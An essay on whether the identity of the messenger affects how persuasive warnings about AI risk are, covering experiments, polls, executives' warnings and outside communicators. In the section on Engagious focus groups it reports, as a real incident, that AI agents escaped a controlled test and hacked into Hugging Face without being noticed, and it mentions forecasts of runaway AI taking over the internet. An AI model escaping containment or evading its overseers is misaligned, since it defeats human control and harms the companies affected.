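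Four weeks later, the less credible sources were as likely as the more credible ones to have changed people's minds, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the experiment. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it.

Psychologists call a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source the sleeper effect, and it has proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to find it in seven attempts with 656 people. They did find that the influence of a credible source declined over time when people were unprepared to argue back. The decline is thus better established than the delayed rise. Most survey experiments question people minutes after they have read something, so the messenger effect they measure may be larger than the one that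 remains a month later.

### When the speaker's name should matter most

The source of a claim should matter most when people pay little attention to it, or when they couldn't check it even if they tried. A reader who works through an argument can judge it by its reasons, but someone who only glances at a headline has little to go on except the subject and the speaker. Both conditions often apply to warnings about AI, since many people see only the headline and hardly any could test whether a model is dangerous.

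Some evidence from conversations with chatbots fits this account. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system, and the 584 whose belief had weakened explained what they had found persuasive. Most mentioned facts, evidence or logic, and far fewer mentioned the system's trustworthiness or expertise, though people do not always know what persuaded them. The conversations were also tailored to each person's beliefs, which holds people's attention and makes them more likely to consider the arguments. Among the 474 whose belief had not weakened, some complained that the AI was untrustworthy or lacked objectivity, so doubts about a source may mainly give people a reason to reject what it says.

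The source still matters when people pay attention. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), respondents saw either a neutral message or a short one implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. The chatbot then tried to correct a mistaken belief, under instructions to stay truthful in every case. It still changed minds, but the suggestion of bias reduced its effect by 28%.

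### A scientist and a news article on AI's energy use

Brodeur and colleagues ran the best-documented messenger experiment on AI itself, as part of a study in which they gave Americans positive or negative texts about AI's environmental impact. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and a control group read nothing.

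Each text had two versions that differed only in the attribution. One cited a scientist or a scientific study, and the other "a recent news article", with a matching link. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each group's average answer differed from the control group's.

| Outcome | Text | From a scientist | From a news article |
|---|---|---|---|
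| AI will be good for the environment | Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| | Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI will be good for humanity | Negative | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| | Positive | −0.7 | +4.3 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental regulation | Negative | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| | Positive | −2.5 | −6.0 |
| Government should subsidise AI-run heating and cooling | Negative | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| | Positive | +14.5 | +16.4 |

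The texts changed beliefs about the environment substantially, and by almost the same amount whichever source they came from. The negative text was about 2 points less effective when it came from the scientist, but given the spread of answers, the true difference could plausibly range from about 10 points less effective to about 6 points more effective.

Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes for each of two texts, and the messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome. Readers of the positive text were 9 points keener on an AI-enabled fridge when the text cited scientists. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant differences in 28 comparisons, so the fridge result is probably due to chance.

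This result suggests that stated trust may be a poor predictor of persuasion. Before the experiment began, respondents in the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and in the news media at 47, yet the two sources were almost equally persuasive. University researchers also came first when the Future of Life Institute asked whom people would trust for guidance on AI safety, but that lead may likewise give them almost no advantage in persuading people.

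One objection is that the two messengers were too similar. The news article relayed research findings, with figures in terawatt-hours and percentages that no reader would have taken for a reporter's own work, so people who distrust newspapers could still have believed the scientists behind the story. Neither source was a named or pictured person, such as an executive, politician or celebrity, and neither had a financial interest in the answer. The result shows that a scientific claim loses little persuasive force when a journalist reports it. It doesn't show whether Sam Altman and a bishop would be equally persuasive about the risk of losing control of AI.

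The experiment was also about energy, which people can picture in terms of a power bill. The regulation was environmental, so the experiment did not measure support for testing AI models or slowing their development.

The study's respondents also read more carefully than most people would outside a survey, because Brodeur and colleagues excluded the fastest 5% in each group and those who could not say afterwards what the study had been about. A speaker's name should matter least to careful readers. Respondents also had to say who the source was, but Brodeur and colleagues report only whether they had understood the text as positive or negative, so some may never have noticed the attribution.

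A similar result from another field makes the finding a little less surprising. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read on home heating choices, which used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The content of the message had a substantial effect, but the choice of messenger made no difference.

### How small an effect these studies can detect

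"No significant difference" can mean that two messengers are equally persuasive, or that the study was too small to tell. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study has a good chance of detecting is:

detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) SD

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the averages of two such groups typically differ by chance alone. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to one in 20, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The table applies the formula to several group sizes. Its last column converts the result to percentage points for a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split.

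| People per group | Detectable effect | On a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.54 SD | 27 points |
| 106 | 0.38 SD | 19 points |
| 428 | 0.19 SD | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 6 points |
| 1,570 | 0.10 SD | 5 points |

Brodeur and colleagues had about 428 people in each group and designed their study to detect an effect of 0.20 SD. On beliefs about the environment, 0.19 SD is about 11 points. The texts moved those beliefs by 20 to 30 points, so the study would probably have detected a difference if one messenger had been half as persuasive as the other.

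The experiment had much less chance of detecting a messenger effect on support for regulation, where 0.19 SD is about 9 points. The negative text raised support by only 5.4 points on average, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. Either change could be due to chance, though the difference between them could not. A messenger who doubled or cancelled the effect of the negative text would usually have gone undetected. The finding that the messenger hardly matters is therefore fairly solid for beliefs but weak for support for regulation, the outcome campaigners would most like to know about.

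The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist, which is statistically significant, and by 3.3 points when it came from a news article, which is not. But the 4.3-point difference between the sources could easily be chance with groups of this size, so it doesn't show that scientists are better at winning support for rules. Support was also slightly higher when the positive text came from the scientist. Averaged over both texts, the scientist's readers were about 4 points more favourable to regulation, which is again within the range of chance, though a larger study might find a real difference.

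An experiment in China included more of the messengers who take part in arguments about AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) covers 635 adults from an online panel in April 2026. Each saw a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, about an AI risk that the study classed as either visible or invisible. The post stayed on screen for 40 seconds and came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or "science key opinion leaders", meaning people with a large following for their posts about science.

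The six sources and two kinds of risk divide participants into 12 groups of about 53 people. Comparing two groups could detect only effects of about 0.54 SD or more, which is larger than nearly anything in this field. Combining the two kinds of risk gives about 106 people per source and lowers the detectable effect to 0.38 SD, still twice that of the American study. Six sources also make 15 possible pairs, so one significant difference among them would be weak evidence. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. Support for rules was not among the main measures.

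Party differences are even harder to detect. To test whether a messenger works better on Democrats than on Republicans, researchers must split each group by party and compare the effects. If the parties are equal in size, the smallest detectable difference is twice the figure in the table, so matching the original precision would take four times as many people.

### The subject of the warning

In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, switching from the negative text to the positive one moved beliefs about the environment by about 50 points, while switching the source moved them by 2 points or less. This comparison exaggerates how much the message matters relative to the source, because the two texts made opposite claims and the two sources were much alike. People planning a campaign have already decided to warn people, so they need a comparison of different warnings to decide which danger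 to put first.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 warnings on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Respondents saw four warnings at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so each warning appeared about 3,500 times in all.

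Warnings about jobs and children were the most persuasive, and warnings about human extinction were the least. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction fell in between, while inequality and mental health were also among the less persuasive themes. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. On jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than appeals to consensus, the message style closest to relying on someone else's authority.

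The method ranks messages against one another but does not show whether any of them changed people's minds, because the study had no control group and did not measure support before and after. A warning about jobs may have ranked near the top because many people already believed it. A warning about extinction could rank last and still shift opinion more, if readers had not considered the risk before.

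Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy message could lower its average. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme. Without that message, people would have chosen the theme as best about as often as worst. All the researchers work for campaign or policy organisations and wanted to find out what would mobilise the public. They argue that thoughts of death make people defensive and that runaway AI is too remote from everyday experience, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that either explanation applies to AI.

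A warning about extinction can change minds in the right setting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation on the subject. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and it rose most among those who had known least beforehand. These people had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, and their starting estimate of 50% was far from typical. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may also reflect what people thought the organisers hoped to hear. Still, extinction can evidently hold the attention of people who have come to hear about it, even though it draws less attention than other themes in a 15-question survey.

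Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and styles of appeal but not speakers, so this evidence does not establish that only content matters. A parent may be the best person to talk about children, and a former weapons inspector the best person to talk about weapons. Only an experiment that varied the theme and the speaker together could show this.

### Endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines

Research on COVID-19 shows that the messenger can matter a great deal when people already have strong feelings about the speaker. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers described one to 14,946 people and asked how likely they were to get it. Some heard that a particular person or organisation had endorsed it, while a control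 group heard of no endorsement.

About two-thirds of the control group said they were likely to get the vaccine. An endorsement by Donald Trump, then president, lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points, while one by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, raised it by 5.5. The difference between the two messengers was almost 15 points, or about 0.3 SD. Brodeur and colleagues would very probably have detected an effect of that size.

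Trump's endorsement of the vaccine had a negative effect on average, but it put Democrats off and made strong Republicans keener. Fauci's endorsement worked about equally well on both parties. When the two men endorsed the vaccine together, Trump's negative average effect and the split between the parties both disappeared.

By April 2021, most people eager for a Covid vaccine had received one. Baxter-King and colleagues then tested a new set of endorsers on 7,249 unvaccinated people. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9. None of the eight endorsements raised it on average, including those of the basketball player LeBron James and the news presenter Jorge Ramos. Fauci's effect had turned slightly negative, but not significantly so. The April sample differed from October's, because people whom a famous doctor could persuade may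 already have been vaccinated. Those who remained may have felt pressured by a famous name. Celebrity endorsements may also fail to increase support for an unpopular message about AI.

In two other experiments, respondents chose between rules on wearing masks. Half of them saw one option labelled "Following CDC recommendations", referring to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency. The phrase raised support for that option by 6 points in June 2021 and by 1.5 points in September, with no difference between the parties. Because it added an institution's name to an otherwise identical option, the result is also evidence about messengers, although Baxter-King and colleagues class the phrase as guidance, not endorsement. An agency that people saw as doing its ordinary job raised support slightly across parties, whereas politicians had divided people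 or reduced support.

These results apply only partly to AI. Respondents were deciding whether to have an injection, a more personal matter than whether a company should have to test its models. The first experiment also took place weeks before a presidential election in which the pandemic was a central issue, whereas AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Attaching a politician's name to an AI proposal might therefore reduce support less, but it might also make the proposal a partisan issue.

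*Valuing Free Speech*, an Oxford master's thesis by Berry, found a weaker reaction on another question of technology policy. Berry showed 3,181 Americans hypothetical posts by Democratic or Republican Senate leaders about regulating speech, online or in public. The posts had no consistent significant effect on their views. Berry points out that a single post is a weak signal, and views on free speech may be unusually firm.

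The comparison is also limited because Trump is so well known. Everybody in the October 2020 sample had an opinion of him, whereas many people who saw a warning from Dario Amodei would never have heard of Amodei and could hardly react to his reputation. They could still react to the words "chief executive of an AI company", so an experiment might find a large messenger effect if it included his job title but none if it gave only his name.

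### Executives, researchers and generalists in one experiment

No published experiment appears to have had an executive, an AI researcher and a generalist communicator give the same warning to randomly chosen audiences and then measured public support for safety measures. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which reports an experiment on messages about AI, says that the source is one factor that can alter a message's effect in the real world, and gives academic institutions and industry executives as examples. The Chinese study comes closest, since its sources included AI companies, scientists and popular science figures, but its groups were small and it mainly measured trust, credibility and fear rather than support for safety measures.

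The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. With three messenger groups and a control group, each of 1,570 people, it would need about 6,300 respondents, fewer than took part in the first COVID-19 endorsement experiment. It could detect a difference of 0.10 SD, or about 5 percentage points on an evenly split question. Surveying the same people again a month later would show whether the advantage faded as it did at Yale.

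Choosing the speakers is harder, because any one executive differs from any one professor in more than his job. Hovland and Weiss used eight sources on four topics so that the peculiarities of a single source would not decide the result. An experiment on AI would likewise need several executives, several researchers and several generalists, some famous and some unknown, all giving the same warning word for word. All of them would also have to be able to give that warning believably, which is difficult because a text that sounds natural from a priest may sound very strange from the head of OpenAI.

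## Warnings that come from AI executives

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI laboratories had signed a letter asking for a slower pace and international coordination, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. Amodei, Altman and Musk all sell the technology they were warning about, and TechRadar reported in August that most young Americans distrust all three.

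When Altman calls AI dangerous, even someone who distrusts him may have reason to believe him more than usual, because the admission may hurt his business. But the warning may instead help his business, in which case the listener learns little from it.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Lawyers have long given extra weight to statements that harm the person making them, because people seldom invent such statements. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested whether the same idea applies to persuasion. Participants read an article arguing that prosecutors and courts should have either more power or less, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he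 argued for more.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias is a distorted view of the facts that comes from the speaker's background, and reporting bias is adjusting what he says to suit his audience. Students in their experiment read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they thought the speaker had a business background or had been addressing the company's supporters, since neither would have led him to attack the company.

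Like the businessman who attacks the polluter, an AI executive who warns of a catastrophe is arguing against their own interests, because the warning invites regulation and may frighten off customers. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reasoned this way when she supported a slowdown. She told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology are clear about the danger, politicians should be too.

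Some people in the industry evidently think the warnings harm it. In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. Huang would have no reason to complain if talk of doom were simply good advertising for everyone who sells AI. A warning could still benefit the company that gives it while harming its competitors and suppliers.

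The speaker's interest was also clear in the two experiments, since anyone reading the criminal's article would know that he'd prefer weaker courts. Real audiences disagree about where an AI executive's interest lies.

### How a warning can serve the speaker

A chief executive who tells investors that his product could end civilisation is also telling them that it is extremely powerful. Impressing them may be worth more to him than the customers he loses by frightening people.

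He may also want rules that hurt his competitors. A company with thousands of employees can afford safety tests and lawyers that a start-up can't. Clubic reports that Mistral, the French AI developer, rejected the idea of a pause and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. As a competitor, Mistral also has an interest in the matter.

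Someone who thinks an executive's warning is an advertisement has reason to doubt the danger, while someone who thinks it is a bid for rules that favour the executive's company might accept the danger and doubt only the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders believes the danger is real but is hostile to the executives. At a Washington forum in September, he called for a far stronger response to AI and accused the rich men who control it of pursuing "even more wealth and more power", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

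What the executive asks for also matters. A slowdown that binds every company hurts the leading ones less than stopping alone, because nobody can overtake them. *Politico*, an account of the September debate in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, it could look like collusion and break American competition law. Executives would therefore have a legal reason to ask the government to impose a slowdown, whether they sincerely wanted one or wanted to protect their lead.

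Actions are harder to dismiss when the speaker has something to lose by them. Kommersant reports that Altman said that, because of safety concerns, OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Delaying a share sale is expensive, but companies also do it for other reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much safety affected the decision. Amodei took a different kind of risk when he warned that a "swarm" of runaway AI models might take over the internet within six to 12 months. Anyone can check that forecast once the 12 months have passed, and a false alarm would damage his reputation.

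Even resigning does not convince everyone that a warning is sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that he insisted his post was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators did not believe him.

### How far each reading should change a listener's mind

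Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is gravely dangerous, and then hears an executive say that it is. How far she should change her mind depends on how much likelier he would be to say so if the danger were real:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real puts the odds at 1 to 9. If warning people is bad for business, an executive will rarely do it without cause. He might, for example, warn people 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. A warning would then be eight times as likely if the danger were real, so the listener's odds should rise to 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%.

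If warnings are good for business, an AI executive has a reason to give them whether or not the danger is real. For example, he might warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it were not. His warning would then be only 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real. A listener who had put the chance of danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 1.6 to 9, or about 15%.

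Counting cases gives the same answers. The table imagines 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | If warnings hurt business | If warnings help business |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies whose makers give a warning | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless technologies whose makers give a warning | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Share of all warnings that are justified | 40 of 85 (47%) | 80 of 530 (15%) |

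In this example, which uses invented percentages, the cynical listener should still become slightly more worried, from 10% to 15%. A self-serving warning would be evidence *against* the danger only if executives were more likely to give one when there was nothing to fear.

Even a modest suspicion that an executive gains from warnings makes a warning much weaker evidence, because most false alarms come from executives who gain by them. If the woman thinks there is a one-in-four chance that warnings help the executive's business, her belief should rise to only about 25%, much closer to the cynic's 15% than to 47%.

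Support from other executives may add less evidence than it seems to. Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei, and all three run companies with similar customers and similar reasons to want certain rules. If they share a motive for exaggerating, the second and third warnings add little to the first. If the three warnings were instead independent, and each was 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, together they would be about four times as likely and would raise belief in the danger from 10% to 31%.

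### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

The most direct evidence on whether people see such warnings as sincere or as marketing comes from a poll reported by Clubic. Public First surveyed 2,094 adults in France for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking about AI lab employees who warn that AI could cause extinction. About half (49%) thought the employees sincerely believed in the danger, 25% thought the warnings were marketing to make the companies' products look powerful, and the rest chose neither. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% suspected marketing.

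People might doubt executives' sincerity more than employees', because executives have more to gain and less to fear from speaking out. Believing that a speaker is sincere removes only one of the doubts that Eagly and colleagues described. An engineer may be sincere and still have a distorted view because she spends her days among colleagues who expect AI to transform the world.

People who reject warnings about extinction from AI seldom say it is because they distrust the speakers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did many university researchers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree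 with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed.

Of those 342, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said people would stay in control of AI (9%), pointed to its benefits (9%), thought it incapable of such harm (5%) or dismissed the idea as science fiction (3%).

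The themes Rethink Priorities listed did not include distrust of the people who signed. One listed theme had only two mentions, so objections to the signatories must have been very rare, if there were any. One respondent complained that "tech giants" take no responsibility for what they create, but was talking about social media and added that people could use AI well if they learned from past mistakes.

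This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Rethink Priorities does not report telling respondents who had signed the statement, and people can't object to signatories they don't know about. Respondents also may not know their own reasons, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. The sample was young and came from Prolific, the website that Brodeur and colleagues used. But the study does show that many people had objections that greater trust in the speaker would not have answered. Several respondents, for example, thought the comparison with nuclear war was absurd, and they could have thought so whoever had made it.

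### The Engagious focus groups

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing what happens when a campaign relies on executives' warnings. In July and August 2026 it played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in these "dial tests" turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages appeal to them.

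Engagious tested the first script on 28 and 29 July. Its argument was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies providing the technology, had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident. During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without either company noticing at first. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that people no longer saw future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

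The comparison can't show that executives are poor messengers, because Engagious changed the kind of evidence as well as the people cited for it. It replaced the executives' opinions with an event, and an AI system that has already broken out of a test is a reason for concern whoever describes it. Separating the two effects would take at least four scripts, with an executive and an outsider each giving the general warning and each describing the incident.

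Other parts of the script changed too. In the first round, participants were unimpressed by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used AI did not think it had made them dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive to what came next.

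Focus groups are small, and Engagious's summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Engagious also didn't assign people to the scripts at random, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade than the July ones. The subject may have been as much of a problem as the speakers. Warnings about extinction also did worst in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which didn't attribute them to anyone.

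Trust in the industry does not easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives in July. Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do, so if people believed the companies they trusted, conservatives should have been more convinced. Liberals may have been readier to hear the warning because they were already more worried. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Another possibility is that an executive's warning sounds more like a confession to people who think badly of the industry, much as readers in 1966 were struck by a criminal who wanted stronger courts. Engagious did not test either explanation.

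For anyone campaigning for safety measures, the more useful result may be one that hardly depends on the speaker. In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- risk tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
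- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

People can want AI safety measures for ordinary reasons, even if they don't believe Amodei's warnings of catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

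### Opinion after the essay and the letter

Although most Americans followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, none of the main September polls reported a before-and-after test of Amodei's essay. Pollsters asked far more often about concern in general than about the people raising it.

Polls by Reuters and Ipsos come closest to a comparison over time. They found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since they began asking in March, according to The Straits Times. A three-point change between polls of this size could easily be chance. Coxon's resignation and continuing news about Hugging Face could also have caused it, and the employees' letter came before both polls, so the change can't show the letter's effect.

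Public First began its survey for Politico just after Amodei's essay appeared. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Only 7% saw no risk, Interia reports. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, there is no way to tell how many of the 63% held that view before the essay.

On the second day of the survey, Donald Trump called the talk of extinction a hoax. People who had voted for him in 2024 were split, with 44% wanting to pause AI development and 40% wanting to continue, while voters on the left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, according to Blaze Media. Trump's statement may have swayed some of his voters, or most may not have heard it before they answered.

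Support for a pause was much the same in countries where the American executives are less prominent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Public First asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and that support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The warnings had made news in all these countries, so the similarity doesn't show whether they affected opinion.

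In a late September poll by Opinium, almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Priya Minhas of Opinium attributed this to high-profile warnings from people inside the industry, but King Charles had also spoken of "existential dangers". Some people may also have been losing interest in chatbots anyway and cited the warnings because they were a more flattering reason.

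If even half of these respondents are right about their reasons, AI companies have lost customers because of the warnings. That supports the view that executives who give such warnings are speaking against their own interest. The warnings could still help the companies with investors and governments, whom Opinium did not survey.

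## The argument for communicators from outside AI research

If people doubt the motives of executives who warn about AI, somebody else could give the warning instead. In Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman says he wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI risk in their own communities. Sherman spent decades in television and video production and now runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for online video makers, and Alex McCoy of the political advocacy group Humans First make related points in the article.

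None of them lays the argument out step by step, but it seems to need five claims:

1. Many people distrust those who build AI.
2. They do not separate independent researchers from the industry.
3. A speaker whom people distrust persuades them less.
4. Outsiders have the trust of audiences that insiders can't win over, or can reach audiences that insiders can't.
5. Outsiders can describe the risk accurately.

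If all five are true, people from outside AI research should be better than researchers or executives at raising awareness of the danger. An argument based on audience size depends on much less. If outsiders reach more people and get the facts right, they could raise more awareness even if everybody trusted AI researchers completely.

### Whether people confuse researchers with the industry

The best supported of these claims, at least in the United States, is that the public distrusts the people who build AI. The main objection is that much of this distrust is vague. Most people have no opinion of any particular AI company, so an unknown engineer from Anthropic may face indifference more often than hostility.

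There is much less evidence that people lump independent researchers together with the industry. No published survey appears to have asked people whether they do. The best support comes from people who know the field and worry about how it looks. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders would find it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives. Daniel Filan, another researcher, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

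Viewers who suspect that an AI safety researcher has ties to the industry will sometimes be right, because people and money move between AI companies and the AI safety movement. Jeffrey Ladish worked at Anthropic before he founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

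But people do seem to distinguish independent researchers from AI companies when the difference is made clear. University researchers came first in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of trusted sources, far ahead of the companies. By Singh's own account, most of the public reacts to the AI safety community with "Who are you guys?", and people who have never heard of a group can't be confusing it with OpenAI. Confusion is more likely when a news programme introduces someone only as an "AI expert", which would fit the moderate trust in AI scientists that Walter and colleagues found. In that case, a caption naming the speaker's university might help as much as a different speaker.

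Studies on other subjects give good support to the claim that distrusted speakers persuade less. Yale students ignored *Pravda*'s claims about submarines, and Donald Trump's endorsement of a vaccine made Democrats less willing to take it. In the experiment on AI by Brodeur and colleagues, the scientist had no clear advantage over a news article that people trusted less. The Yale results are also weak evidence that a suspect motive hurts a speaker more than a lack of expertise does. Trust is therefore a fairly strong reason to replace a chief executive as the messenger, but a weak reason to replace a professor.

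### Audience size and effect per person

Credibility affects how much a warning changes each listener. Reach is how many listeners there are. The total effect depends on both:

total effect = number of people reached × average effect per person

Suppose a professor with 100,000 listeners and a video maker with a million give the same warning, and each raises a listener's support for safety tests by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The messenger effect is zero, but the video maker produces ten times the total increase in support. The professor would have to be more than ten times as persuasive to produce a larger total increase.

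Real audiences differ by more than that. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a video ControlAI paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* it sponsored got 1.8 million. Each had roughly 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. Researchers running experiments on AI have struggled to detect any messenger effect, so a difference in credibility is very unlikely to make up for a gap this large.

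View counts overstate the advantage, though, because a viewer may have left after a minute, or may have watched five similar videos and already been worried. The effect may also fade within weeks. And a video that makes the danger look ridiculous does more damage the more people watch it.

AI researchers can also reach large audiences, often by appearing with outsiders who bring the audience and often its trust. Ladish, an AI researcher, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and features prominently in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which has 5.8 million views on YouTube. The blog post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes a similar case, in which Russ Roberts, who hosts the economics podcast *EconTalk*, interviewed the writer Erik Hoel about the risk of extinction. Roberts had been highly sceptical in earlier interviews but seemed largely won over.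 His listeners are older, more conservative and less interested in technology than the people who usually hear about AI risk.

Some experimental evidence suggests that online creators can change their followers' opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators between August and December 2024. They randomly varied whether the recommended creators posted mostly about politics, mostly about other things or never about politics, and whether participants were paid to follow them. Gizmodo reported the result under the headline *‘Non-Political’ Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audience’s Politics, Study Finds*.

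This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes a cookery channel could teach people about AI. But the study concerned left-leaning politics during an election, and following somebody for months is very different from watching one sponsored video. None of the groups followed an AI researcher, so the result doesn't show that outsiders are more persuasive than insiders.

### The video makers of 2026

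By 2026, several organisations were paying for such videos. The Frame Fellowship, which Singh launched, supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society. About a dozen people finished the programme in Berkeley that spring, including former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about novels. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

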